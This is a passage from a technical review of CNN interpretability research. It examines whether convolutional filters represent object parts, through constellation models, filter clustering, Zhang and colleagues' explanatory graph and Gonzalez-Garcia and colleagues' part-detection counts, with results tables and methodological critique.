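| CUB200-2011, AlexNet | 52.2 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 8.2 |
| CUB200-2011, VGG-19 | 71.9 | 79.4 | 81.0 | 1.6 |
| Stanford Dogs, AlexNet | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.6 | 5.3 |
| Oxford Pets, AlexNet | 78.6 | 82.7 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Oxford Pets, VGG-19 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 91.6 | 1.2 |
| Oxford Flowers, AlexNet | 90.4 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 1.4 |
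| Oxford Flowers, VGG-19 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 1.1 |
| Caltech-256, AlexNet | 71.4 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 0.2 |

The constellation outperforms random channels in every row, but by very different amounts. On the bird photographs, the gain falls from 8.2 points with AlexNet to 1.6 with VGG-19. This is only partly because VGG-19 makes fewer errors with random channels. The constellation also removed a smaller share of those errors, about 8 per cent compared with about 21 per cent for AlexNet.

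Perhaps more of VGG-19's channels peak on the bird, so even a random handful peaks in useful places. A peak doesn't have to fall exactly on the beak, because the larger of the two patches cropped around it covers a fifth of the photograph. For the birds, the classifier also received features from an estimated box around the whole animal. Those features may account for some of the jump from no parts to random channels, and they leave less to gain from choosing channels well.

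Caltech-256 is a different task, with 256 categories of varied everyday objects that can usually be told apart without comparing the same small part in each. The categories also have no common layout. All birds have a head above a breast, so channels that fit one species will tend to fit the next, but the ten channels selected most often across 256 unrelated categories are a compromise. Simon and Rodner describe part proposals in this setting as generic interest points, not as detectors of particular parts of particular objects. A gain of 0.2 points is about what one would expect if arrangement hardly mattered here. Simon and Rodner give no result for random channels with VGG-19 on this dataset.

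Even the 8.2 points have more than one explanation. Selecting channels by arrangement removes those that peak on leaves, and keeping the crops on the bird would help a classifier even if each channel did not stay on one part. To separate this effect from that of channels staying on parts, a control could use channels that usually peak on the bird but at unstable displacements from one another. Without that control, the result supports using stable arrangement to exclude background channels, but it does not establish whether each remaining channel stands for a part.

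Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. Before classification, they trained AlexNet further on patches of bird images that contained the peaks of at least three of the five best-fitting channels. With eight parts, this gave 68.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.1 after further training on whole photographs and 67.2 after training on images cropped to hand-drawn boxes. The group of peaks thus indicated where the bird was about as well as a human did, but that is information about the whole animal, not its parts.

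Simon and Rodner suggested using combinations of channels, which might locate parts better than treating each channel as one part.

### Clusters of channels

In *The Application of Two-level Attention Models in Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2015) took a network like AlexNet, trained on birds or dogs, and clustered the filters in its fourth layer by the similarity of their weights. To find a part, they added up the responses of all the filters in a cluster and took the image patch with the highest total. With three clusters for birds, one detected heads and another detected bodies. They dropped the third because it contained the filters with noisy patterns and made classification worse.

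The method groups filters with similar weights and does not use position. These filters respond to similar patterns, such as a bird's head in several poses, so a group detects one part more robustly but provides no evidence about neighbouring parts. On CUB200-2011, the part detectors alone gave 64.9 per cent accuracy, patches of the whole bird gave 67.6, and the two together gave 69.7.

In *Learning Multi-Attention Convolutional Neural Network for Fine-Grained Image Recognition*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2017) clustered VGG-19's 512 channels by where they respond most strongly. They described each channel by a list of coordinates giving that location in every training image. Channels whose peaks are consistently close together end up in the same cluster.

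This sounds like the search for a constellation, but it finds something else. Let $\delta_i$ be the displacement between two channels' peaks in image $i$, and $\bar\delta$ its average over $n$ images. The squared distance between the two lists of coordinates is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2=n\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\delta_i-\bar\delta\rVert^2$$

The last term measures how much the displacement varies, and only this term matters in a constellation, because the shift vectors account for the average. The term before it grows with the average displacement. If a bird's head and feet stayed exactly 100 pixels apart in every photograph, their channels would be ideal members of one constellation, yet each image would add 10,000 to the distance between their lists. Clustering by peak position therefore tends to group filters that respond at the same place. That fits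 the 2017 wording of the neighbour assumption, in which other filters respond at similar map positions, but it doesn't test the 2018 wording about neighbouring parts.

On four example birds, one of Zheng and colleagues' initial clusters landed on the head every time. Another landed on the feet of one bird, the tail of the next, then a beak, then a wing. Some clusters overlapped. Four pictures are weak evidence, but they show directly where the clusters landed, and they suggest that only the head had a reliable group of filters.

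The method improved when Zheng and colleagues trained the groups directly, with one penalty for a group whose response spreads out over the image and another for groups whose responses overlap. Accuracy on CUB200-2011 rose from 82.0 to 85.3 per cent. It reached 86.5 per cent when they also retrained the convolutional filters to recognise species from the parts, and the four groups came to respond to the head, breast, wing and feet. So a network can have consistent groups for several neighbouring parts, but in this case the original training had not produced them. Using six groups instead of four brought no further improvement.

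### Part discovery after single channels

Most work on unsupervised part discovery, which looks for recurring object parts without part labels, has since stopped using the single channel as its unit. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) uses non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate a CNN's activations as sums of a few recurring combinations of channels. Each combination can mark a part even if none of its channels does so alone.

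Guo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Feature Alignment*, clustered activation vectors from VGG-16, each containing the values of all channels at one position, and turned each cluster centre into a filter of a new layer. These filters found bicycle parts reasonably well but fired inconsistently from one image to another. To correct this, they found images of the same kind of object in a similar pose, shifted and stretched the feature maps until they matched, and averaged them. They used the average as the target for further training, so a response that appeared at some spot in one image but not in its matches counted as an error. Their detectors reached a mean AP of 37.8 on a dataset of vehicle parts, at least 4.2 points above earlier methods. Like the penalties for channel groups, this method trains for consistent position because the network did not already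 have enough of it.

Most of the recent methods start from vision transformers. In *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025) learn a descriptor for each part. Each descriptor is a list of numbers that they compare with the full feature vector at every position. They train the descriptors by hiding patches of the image and using the descriptors to help restore those patches. They allow parts to be absent, since an object may be partly hidden.

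In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) find parts without further training. They divide the object into regions along visible edges, average the features of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, within each region, and cluster the averages. On CUB200-2011 with 16 parts, their error in locating the marked points was 4.35, compared with 5.14 for the method of Xia and colleagues, although their regions agreed less well with the reference parts. They group regions by feature similarity and never check whether the parts keep stable displacements, but position can still affect the grouping because DINO's features carry information about spatial layout.

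*RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (Yang, Neskovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose units are register tokens, extra vectors that collect information from the image patches and pass it back. Patches can communicate only through a small number of these registers. After training without part labels, individual registers tend to respond to regions that resemble object parts. With 12 registers, these regions overlapped the labelled parts in the PartImageNet dataset by 41.1 per cent on average, compared with 32.6 per cent for a standard transformer of the DINO family.

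*OPAL* (2026) describes an image classifier that still uses channels. It adds a new set of them after the last convolutional stage and makes them compete. At every position, it converts their values into shares that sum to one, so one channel's share can grow only if the others' combined share shrinks. This encourages the channels to specialise in different regions of the object. If two channels peaked on neighbouring parts, the competition would be a likely reason, so the result would be weak evidence about an ordinary CNN, where any number of filters can respond strongly at the same position.

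## The explanatory graph: using neighbours to decide which peaks are parts

Simon and Rodner's constellation model allows each channel one location per image. The explanatory graph, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2017 and extended in 2018, treats each peak in a channel's feature map separately. One map may have peaks on a horse's head, its neck and a fence behind it. Peak height doesn't reliably show which of these lie on parts, since a peak on a part can be weaker than one caused by noise. The graph therefore keeps a peak as a part pattern if it stays at a steady offset from particular peaks of other filters across images.

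### Nodes and edges

Zhang and colleagues first fine-tune a network to recognise one animal category in photographs cropped to the animal. They use no part labels. Each layer of the graph corresponds to one convolutional layer, and each node to one recurring peak of one filter.

For VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues used the ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth convolutional layers, which have 512 filters each. They gave every filter 40 nodes in the two lower layers and 20 in the two upper ones, which makes 61,440 nodes in all. They fixed these numbers in advance, so the method does not determine how many parts a filter responds to. A filter that responded only to beaks would still receive 20 or 40 nodes.

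Each node has a prior position, written $\mu$, which is roughly where its peak lies in a typical image. Edges connect the node to its neighbours, which here means $M=15$ nodes in the layer above. Below the top layer, only the differences between prior positions matter. If a node's prior position is 20 pixels to the right of a neighbour's, the graph places the node's peak 20 pixels to the right of that neighbour's position in the current image.

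### Treating a feature map as a set of observations

To measure how well a set of nodes accounts for a feature map, the method treats the map as a collection of observations, which Zhang and colleagues call "activation entities". A cell with a value of 3 counts as three observations at that position, and a cell with a value of 0.5 counts as half an observation. The number of observations at cell $x$ is $F(x)=\beta\max(f_x,0)$, where $f_x$ is the normalised response and the constant $\beta$ is 1. The method projects all positions onto the image so that it can compare layers with different grids.

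The nodes of a filter then form a mixture model, which explains a set of observations as coming from several overlapping sources. Each of the filter's $N$ nodes is one source. An extra source accounts for noise, and it is equally likely to produce an observation anywhere on the map. The probability of an observation at position $x$ is

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{N+1}\Big(\gamma\tau+\sum_{V}P(x\mid V)\Big)$$

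where the sum runs over the filter's nodes $V$, $\tau=0.1$ sets the level of the noise source, and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. Where every node's probability is low, the noise source accounts for most of the activation. This is how the model can leave a peak on a fence unexplained.

The neighbours come in through $P(x\mid V)$. Let $U$ be one of the neighbours of $V$, with prior position $\mu_U$, and let $p_U$ be the place where the method has found it in the current image. Then

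$$P(x\mid V)=\gamma\prod_{U}\mathcal N\big(x\;\big|\;\mu_V+(p_U-\mu_U),\ \sigma_U^2\big)^{1/M}$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is a Gaussian, or bell curve. Its centre is the node's prior position, shifted by as much as the neighbour has moved from its own prior position, and $\sigma_U$ is the spread the model allows. The exponent $1/M$ turns the product into a kind of average, so the combined curve has the same spread however many neighbours there are. Without the exponent, 15 neighbours with a spread of 10 pixels each would produce a combined curve with a spread of only 2.6 pixels.

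Once the graph is built, the method locates a node in a new image by picking the cell of the filter's map with the highest score, $F(x)\,P(x\mid V)$, which is the height of the response multiplied by its fit to the neighbours' positions. Because this step doesn't use the noise source, each node gets a location in every image where the map isn't zero everywhere, even if the part is hidden. A low score is the only sign that the location may be wrong.

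### An example in one dimension

Suppose a lower node has a prior position of 120 and two neighbours in the layer above.

| Upper node | Prior position | Position in this image | Shift | Implied position of the lower node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 | +10 | 130 |
| B | 140 | 146 | +6 | 126 |

If both neighbours have the same spread, the centre of the combined curve is the average of the two implied positions, 128. (If the spreads differ, the neighbour with the smaller spread has more weight.) Now suppose that the lower node's filter has a weak peak of height 1 at position 126 and a strong peak of height 10 at position 60. With a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and leaving out the constants that both scores share, the weak peak scores

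$$1\times e^{-(126-128)^2/200}=e^{-0.02}\approx 0.98$$

and the strong one scores

$$10\times e^{-(60-128)^2/200}=10\times e^{-23.12}\approx 9\times10^{-10}$$

The weak peak wins easily. A peak at position 60 would have to be about ten billion times as high to compete with it.

Height still matters at short range. A peak of height 10 at position 145 would score about 2.4 and beat the weak peak, despite lying 17 pixels from the predicted position. With these numbers, a peak ten times as high as the weak one scores higher anywhere within about 21 pixels of 128. The method uses the neighbours to narrow the search to a region, and the filter's own response to choose among the peaks inside it.

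The two upper nodes are also closer together, 36 pixels apart instead of 40, as they would be if the animal were a tenth smaller. The lower node lies midway between them, so the average still gives the correct position. For a node outside the pair, with a prior position of 180, the formula gives 188, but if the animal had shrunk, the node would be at 182. The model corrects for movement but has no term for size or rotation, so it works better for a node with neighbours on all sides.

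### Learning from the top down

Zhang and colleagues learn the prior positions and the edges one layer at a time, beginning with the top layer. After learning a layer, they locate all its nodes in every training image and use those locations to learn the layer below.

Within a layer, each node starts at a random prior position without any real neighbours. The program then repeats three steps 20 times:

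1. For each observation on a filter's map, compute how much of its probability comes from each node and how much from noise.
2. Move each node's prior position towards the observations that it accounts for.
3. For each node, choose 15 neighbours from the layer above that make the training images' feature maps as probable as possible.

The second step follows from the shape of the bell curve. The slope of its logarithm is proportional to the gap between an observation and the predicted position, so observations further from the prediction move the node's prior position more. In the example, the peak at 126 lies 2 pixels below the predicted 128. If similar gaps recurred in other images, the prior position would move from 120 towards 118. Observations count in proportion to their height and to the node's share of them, so a peak that fits another node better has little effect.

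The third step uses a greedy search, which takes the best available choice at each point, because there are too many combinations to try them all. A node in the twelfth layer of VGG-16 has 10,240 candidates above it, and a node in the ninth has 20,480. With so many candidates, chance matches are more likely than in the search for constellations, which was limited to AlexNet's 256 channels.

### What holds the graph in place

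The 2018 wording of the assumption is about filters for neighbouring parts, but the graph's edges always run to the layer above. Zhang (2019), in *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, labels the layers from the top down as patterns for large parts, subparts and even smaller parts. By this description, an edge often relates a piece to the whole that contains it, such as an ear to a face. The graph can use the stable relation between ear and face to locate the ear, but that relation doesn't show that the network has a filter for whatever lies beside the face. The method also never links two nodes in the same layer, where the filters for a head and a breast would be closer in scale.

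This fits the 2017 wording better than the later wording, because the 2017 version treats a part's companions as its sub-regions. Some of the agreement also results from how the network computes its values, since filters in an upper layer take the maps below as input.

The top layer has no layer above it, so its nodes have no neighbours. For them, the model uses a single bell curve around a fixed position in the image:

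$$P(x\mid V)=\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_V,\sigma_V^2)$$

A top-layer node is therefore a filter together with a region of the photograph, for example "filter 300, upper left". This can work because Zhang and colleagues crop the photographs to the animal, so heads and feet turn up in similar places. The node's location still varies with the peaks inside its region, which gives the graph information about the animal's actual position. But the neighbour assumption isn't used to decide which top-layer peaks count as parts, and every lower layer depends on those decisions, directly or through the layers between.

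Zhang and colleagues justify starting from the top layer by saying that patterns in high layers are usually more discriminative, so they can help filter out noise in lower layers. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but it is weaker evidence for the assumption, because a top-layer pattern that represented nothing in particular would still serve as a neighbour for the patterns below if its position were stable.

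### Judging the nodes by eye

Zhang and colleagues built graphs for VGG-16, for ResNets with 50 and 152 layers, and for the encoder of a VAE-GAN, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. In the 2018 version, they covered 37 animal categories from three datasets. They chose animals because their bodies bend, which makes their parts harder to locate than those of rigid objects.

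In one demonstration, they kept only the activations belonging to the top-scoring tenth of the nodes, set the rest to zero, and had a second network reconstruct the photograph from what remained. The reconstructions showed the animals but lost the background and fine detail. This suggests that the scores favour activations on the animal, much as Simon and Rodner's selection of channels favoured the bird, but it doesn't show that each node corresponds to a distinct part.

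Zhang and colleagues tested whether each node represented a single part by measuring the nodes' purity on the bird photographs of CUB200-2011. For each node, they ranked the images by the node's score and took the highest-ranked ones until these made up 30 per cent of its total score. Human raters then counted how many of the marked regions showed the same part of the bird. The nodes were compared with raw filters, which were read either from all the activations on their maps or from only the highest peak. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the nodes represented explicit parts, while the raw filters represented mixtures of parts.

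Purity is relevant to the converse claim, that a peak with stable companions represents a part. However, the comparison with raw filters favours the graph in one respect. Zhang and colleagues report an average over the best $D$ nodes, where $D$ is the number of filters in the layer, and call this a fair comparison. In the VGG-16 layer they tested, the graph has 20,480 nodes for 512 filters, so its average covers only the top 2.5 per cent of nodes, while the baseline averages over all the filters.

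### Location instability

For a second test, Zhang and colleagues turned the steadiness of a node's distance from landmarks, which they take as a sign of a clear meaning, into a number. For each image they measured the distances from the node's location to the bird's head, back and tail, divided by the diagonal of the image. The location instability of the node is the average of the three standard deviations:

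$$\frac{\mathrm{sd}(d_{\text{head}})+\mathrm{sd}(d_{\text{back}})+\mathrm{sd}(d_{\text{tail}})}{3}$$

A lower value means a steadier node. For the raw filters, the measurement uses the location of the highest response. The table gives the results for CUB200-2011.

| Network | Raw filters | Graph nodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 | 54% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 | 36% |
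| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 | 36% |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 | 45% |

In a square photograph 224 pixels wide, the instability for VGG-16 is about 44 pixels for the raw filters and 20 for the nodes. For ResNet-50, it is about 42 and 27. An older method that extracts recurring features directly from images had an instability of 0.1341, so the highest peak of a raw filter was no steadier than those features. The channels chosen by the 2014 method of Simon, Rodner and Denzler had a higher instability, 0.2291.

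These results bear on the stability claim and the converse claim together, but the measure uses distances and ignores direction. If one bird faces left and another faces right, the distances from the eye to the head, back and tail can be the same in both photographs, although the displacements point in opposite directions. The graph uses displacements, so a node that fits birds facing left will usually fit birds facing right badly, but a filter has enough nodes to use different ones for the two poses.

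The choice of images is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues computed each node's instability from the 20 images in which it scored highest, and the score depends partly on how well the node fits its predicted position. A node's 20 images are therefore likely to show birds in similar poses, similarly placed in the crop. A raw filter's 20 images are those in which it responds most strongly, whatever the pose. Even a point fixed at the centre of the crop would keep fairly steady distances from the head and tail in 20 photographs of birds in the same pose. Measuring the raw filters and a fixed point on the nodes' images would show how much of the difference in instability comes from the choice of images.

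The choice of nodes adds to the advantage. Zhang and colleagues used the 500 best nodes and the 500 filters with the strongest activations. For VGG-16, the 500 nodes are under 1 per cent of the total, while the four layers in the graph have only 2,048 filters to choose from.

### The circularity objection

A more general objection is that the selection method itself could produce a good result. The method selects peaks because they keep a stable position relative to other peaks, and the experiment then scores them on whether they keep a stable position.

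In an extreme case, the map of a filter in the tenth layer of VGG-16 would be pure noise, with small positive values scattered at random. Its highest peak would jump about the whole photograph, with a standard deviation of about 65 pixels along each axis. But a node attached to the same map has 15 neighbours that imply a position. The bell curve suppresses everything far from that position, and the method picks one of the random values nearby. If the neighbours follow the bird, so does the node, and its location instability is low even though the filter has contributed nothing.

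Human raters might not notice this, because they judge the region of the photograph around the node's location. If that location follows the bird's breast, every region shows a breast, and the purity would be high too.

The best reply is that Zhang and colleagues built the graph without using the landmarks or any part labels. Peaks on a branch could be steady relative to one another, but they would not normally keep a steady distance from a bird's head, back and tail. Because the test could have failed, its success is evidence that the nodes, taken together, follow the animal's body. The choice of nodes also partly addresses the problem of the pure-noise filter. They tested the nodes with the highest scores, and a node scores highly only if its filter responds strongly near the predicted place. Weak, scattered noise would seldom make the top 500.

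The reply is weaker for a filter that responds strongly to feathers all over the bird. Its map has high values near almost any predicted position on the body, so its nodes would score well and stay in place, and each would appear to stand for a different part. The arrangement of its neighbours holds such a node in place. The landmark test therefore supports a claim about the group of filters more than about any one of them.

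A direct control would repeat the evaluation with a blank map for the node's own filter, giving every cell the same value, so that the node's location depended only on its neighbours. If purity and stability barely changed, the filter's response would have added little, whereas much worse results would show that the peaks mattered. Another control would use fixed positions in the crop for every layer of the graph, as the top layer does, to separate the benefit of neighbours from the benefit of cropping. Neither the 2017 nor the 2018 version reports these controls.

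### Finding heads from three examples

The third experiment is closer to an independent test because it measures whether the nodes can locate a part that a person has marked. Zhang and colleagues gave the method three photographs of each animal category with a box around the head. Each photograph served as one template, to allow for different poses.

For each template, the method retrieves the high-scoring nodes near the marked head and records their displacements from it. In a new photograph, it locates the same nodes, uses each recorded displacement to estimate the head's position, and averages the estimates. It does this for all three templates and keeps the estimate from the one with the highest total score. The error is the normalised distance between the predicted and true positions. The table shows the average errors on CUB200-2011, six animal categories from PASCAL-Part, and 30 animal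 categories from ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Birds (CUB200-2011) | PASCAL-Part animals | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph | 0.0862 | 0.1765 | 0.1250 |
| Patterns selected with part labels | 0.0915 | 0.1767 | 0.1344 |
| Single filters, ImageNet network | 0.2333 | 0.260 | 0.225 |
| Single filters, fine-tuned network | 0.3269 | 0.269 | 0.240 |
| Image patches and a linear classifier | 0.3120 | 0.244 | 0.184 |
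| Object detector, fine-tuned twice | 0.4131 | 0.303 | 0.246 |

The single filters come from the method of Simon, Rodner and Denzler, which picks the channel that best matches a marked part. On the birds, the graph's error is 63 per cent lower than that method's. In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Zhu say the graph cuts localisation errors by about a third compared with the second-best baseline, and Zhang later puts the reduction at between one third and two thirds.

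These comparisons leave out the closest rival, the group's own 2016 method (second row), which also selects activations from a CNN's filters but uses the part labels to do so. The graph's error is about 6 per cent lower than that method's on the birds, 7 per cent lower on the ImageNet animals and practically the same on PASCAL-Part. That a graph built without part labels can match a method that uses them is still notable. But the large gap in the table is between methods that combine many patterns, as both of the group's methods do, and methods that rely on a single filter or patch.

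Combining many nodes can locate a part accurately even when the individual nodes are quite inaccurate. On the birds and the ImageNet animals, each template used a tenth of the graph's nodes, or about 6,100 for VGG-16. If each node placed the head 40 pixels off in a random direction, the average of 100 independent nodes would be off by only about 4 pixels. The graph's nodes are not independent, since many share neighbours, so the real gain is smaller.

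The retrieved nodes don't have to lie on the head either. The weighting that favours nearby nodes has a standard deviation of 0.3 times the image width, or 67 pixels in a 224-pixel photograph, so a node on the breast can be used if its displacement from the head is steady. The experiment therefore supports the stability claim for large groups of nodes and shows that the learned arrangement carries over to new photographs. It provides little evidence for the part claim, that each peak stands for the part it lies on.

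The single-filter method also had a harder task here than the one it was designed for. With only three marked heads, one of hundreds of channels can easily fit them best by chance. Fine-tuning the network on the animal category made the method's results worse on all three datasets, which fits the earlier finding that the most useful bird filters came from ImageNet.

At least one of the baselines that Zhang and colleagues tested on each category did better than the graph on the cows of PASCAL-Part and on six of the 30 ImageNet animals: turtles, dogs, zebras, swine, hippos and elephants. Under a stricter measure, which requires the predicted box to overlap sufficiently with the marked one, the graph succeeded on 39.1 per cent of the ImageNet photographs, compared with 31.9 per cent for the object detector. The graph's lead is smaller on this measure than on distance, partly because it estimates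 only the centre of a head and not its size.

All of these tests were on heads. A test on tails would have been harder and more informative, because even AlexNet's best channel for the tail located it poorly.

### The peaks that the graph discards

All three experiments examine peaks that the graph kept. The forward direction of the neighbour assumption is that peaks on parts have stable companions, and testing it would require examining the peaks that the graph discarded. If many of those lay on beaks and feet, the assumption would be failing as a noise filter, however pure the surviving nodes were. The labelled parts in CUB200-2011 would make it straightforward to count such peaks, but neither version of the work includes a count.

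We also can't use the explanatory graph to measure how often the neighbouring part's filter fires when a given part is present. The method assigns every neighbouring node a location in almost every image, so a node that failed to respond to its part looks much like one that responded weakly. To measure how often the filter fires, we would need a threshold for counting a node as absent and labels showing which parts are visible.

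In 2017, Zhang and colleagues called the explanatory graph a rough representation of the CNN, not an accurate reconstruction of its knowledge. In 2018 they added that separating textural patterns from a filter's other responses was still difficult. This is difficult because the mixture model's noise source dominates only where the nodes' probabilities are low, and a texture that covers an animal's whole flank always puts some activation close to a predicted position. The model can then count that activation as a part.

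Textures matter if the aim is to explain most of what a network does. As an example of the explanation the group wants, Zhang describes a network in which 83 per cent of the information represents object parts, 7 per cent represents textures and 10 per cent remains unexplained. The experiments on the graph do not measure these shares. The group has also tried to avoid the sorting problem by training networks so that each filter responds to a single part.

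## Which object parts have filters of their own

The explanatory graph gives every filter in a layer the same number of nodes, whatever the filter responds to, so it can't be used to count the parts for which a network has filters. The forward direction of the neighbour assumption depends on that count, because the assumption fails when a neighbouring part has no filter. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues made the most complete count. It bears on both the claim that peaks stand for parts and the claim that other filters have peaks on the neighbouring parts.

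### Turning filters into part detectors

The count covers 105 kinds of part from 16 object classes in PASCAL-Part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues merged labels that differ only in position, such as the left and right wheels of a car, and left out tiny parts and those with very few examples. Their main network was an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted for object detection.

For each pairing of a filter with a part, the trained correction turns every peak of the filter into a box. A box counts as correct if its intersection with a marked part is at least 0.4 of their union. Two boxes of equal size that are offset only sideways pass if the offset is no more than 43 per cent of their width. This allows an error of about 43 pixels for a part 100 pixels wide, but less than 9 pixels for a part 20 pixels wide, while neighbouring cells in AlexNet's fifth layer are 16 pixels apart. Small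 parts are therefore harder to locate accurately enough to pass, even if a filter responds to them reliably.

One filter may respond to a part only when it has a certain appearance, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for the best combination of filters for each part. A combination pools the boxes of its members, and the best one gives the pool the highest average precision:

$$\mathbf z^{*}=\arg\max_{\mathbf z}\ \mathrm{AP}\Big(\bigcup_{i:\,z_i=1}\mathrm{det}_i\Big)$$

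Here $z_i$ is 1 if filter $i$ belongs to the combination and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mathrm{det}_i$ is the set of boxes from that filter. The fifth layer has 256 filters, which gives $2^{256}$ possible combinations. That is too many to try, so a genetic algorithm searches among them. It starts with 200 random combinations of about five filters each, scores them, and produces the next 200 by favouring the high scorers, mixing their members and making random changes. It stops after 100 rounds.

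In the fifth layer, the chosen combinations averaged 19 filters and reached a mean AP of 24.2, compared with 19.0 for the best single filter. Pooling the same number of individually best filters gave 18.8. Those filters tend to detect the same instances of a part, and each adds its own false alarms. Pooling all 256 filters gave 9.2.

The network received only crops of single objects, stretched to a fixed size, which keeps each part at a fairly steady position and scale. The crops came from its training photographs. These conditions make parts easier to detect, so the scores would probably be lower in ordinary photographs, with cluttered backgrounds and unfamiliar objects.

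### Thirty-four parts out of 105

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues count a part as having emerged in the network if its best combination of filters scores above 30 AP, a threshold they call generous. In the fifth layer, 34 of the 105 parts pass. They also tried a criterion that ignores false alarms and requires only that the combination find more than half of the part's instances, and 71 parts pass.

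The higher count is more relevant to the claim about neighbouring parts. A filter that fires on saddles and on other things still provides a response next to the wheel whenever it fires on the saddle. But a combination of filters that finds just over half of the saddles leaves nearly half of the wheels without that response, and the pooled peaks of many filters support the claim less well than one filter that responds every time. False alarms also raise the chance that a peak appears in the expected place by accident. The lower count, 34, is the relevant one for someone who wants to treat a peak as a sign that a part is present.

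The result depends on the layer, the network and the training task. The table gives the mean AP of the best combinations over all 105 parts. For VGG-16, the columns refer to the last convolutional layer in blocks 3, 4 and 5.

| Network | Training | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet, then object detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet classification | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
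| AlexNet | Scene recognition | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet | Object detection only | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, then object detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet classification | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

Higher layers do better in every row, though only slightly in the network trained on scenes. Recognising a beach depends less on object parts than recognising a horse does, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that networks seem to learn parts as much as their task requires. The network trained only for object detection probably had too few training photographs. VGG-16, the network used in most of the experiments on the explanatory graph, is only about two points ahead of AlexNet after the same training.

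Filters score much higher on large parts than on small ones. The correlation between a part's AP and its average size relative to the object is 0.7. Some of this difference comes from the scoring method rather than from what the filters have learned. In AlexNet's first layer, where filters respond to simple edges and colours, the best filter still has an AP of 48.7 for horse torsos and 73.0 for bottle bodies. A torso fills so much of the crop that the correction can turn a peak near the middle into a large box that overlaps the torso enough to count as a detection. Without the correction, first-layer filters have an AP of zero for horse and cow torsos.

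Some of the 34 parts may therefore pass mainly because they are large. Bicycle wheels are a more convincing case, since the score of their best single filter rises from 14.2 in the first layer to 57.1 in the fifth. Wheels and people's heads take up only about a fifth of the object, yet score around 60.

### The parts next to a well-detected part

These results can be used to check the neighbour assumption. For each of four objects, the table lists a part that AlexNet's fifth layer detects well, along with the scores of the parts around it.

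| Object | Part | Best single filter | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Wheel | 57.1 | 63.2 |
| | Handlebar | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| | Saddle | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| | Chainwheel | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Horse | Torso | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| | Leg | 23.4 | 33.0 |
| | Head | 16.1 | 27.7 |
| | Ear | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Cat | Head | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| | Ear | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| | Eye | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Aeroplane | Body | 29.3 | 46.3 |
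| | Wing | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| | Engine | 1.6 | 7.0 |

(For the bicycle wheel, the text of the study gives 64.2, a point more than the figures in its table add up to.)

For bicycles, the real network comes close to the imaginary one that recognises them by their wheels alone. Its wheel filters are among the best part detectors in the layer, but the search found no combination of the 256 filters that reliably locates the saddle, handlebar or chainwheel. A method that looked for a peak on the saddle to match one on the wheel would usually find none, or would accept a peak that had some other cause.

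The horse's torso has a neighbour above the threshold, the leg, but the leg needs a combination of 14 filters to reach it. The horse's head falls just short and its ear far short. Cows score better, with 78.8 for the torso and 41.7 for the head. The claim that a filter for one part implies filters for its neighbours therefore holds for some pairs of neighbouring parts but not others, even on the same animal.

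Two neighbouring parts may both score well because of the same filter. For people, the search selected a single filter for the head, with an AP of 58.2, and a single filter for the hair, with an AP of 30.6. Each pairing of filter and part has its own correction, so one filter that responds to the top of the head could produce both results. The neighbour assumption requires a second filter, so counting detectable parts can overstate how many parts have filters of their own.

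### Neighbours that a low score can miss

A network may have a filter that responds to the area around a bicycle's saddle even if the AP for the saddle is low. For example, a filter might respond to the junction of the saddle and its post, which PASCAL-Part doesn't label. The filter's box would overlap the labelled saddle too little to count as a match, but its peak could still keep a very stable displacement from the wheel. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) gives examples of such unnamed parts, including one region that covers both head and neck and another that joins the torso to the tail. It reports filters of this kind mainly in networks trained to have one part per filter, but also a few in ordinary networks.

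The missing filter may also be in another layer. AlexNet's second layer detects cats' eyes with an AP of 12.0, compared with 5.6 in the fifth. Both scores are low, but the difference shows that the highest layer is not always the best place to look for small parts. The explanatory graph links patterns across four layers, so it could use a filter that a search of one layer would miss.

A looser test of location gives higher scores. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used photographs of vehicles to test a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They cropped the photographs so that the shorter side was 224 pixels, and counted a detection as correct if its centre lay within 56 pixels of the marked point. A circle of that radius covers about a fifth of a square crop. The table gives the AP of the best single filter in the last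 layer of the fourth block, after pooling.

| Object | Wheel | Other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 86 | Windscreen 44, headlight 38, rear light 19 |
| Motorbike | 60 | Handlebar 30, seat 22 |

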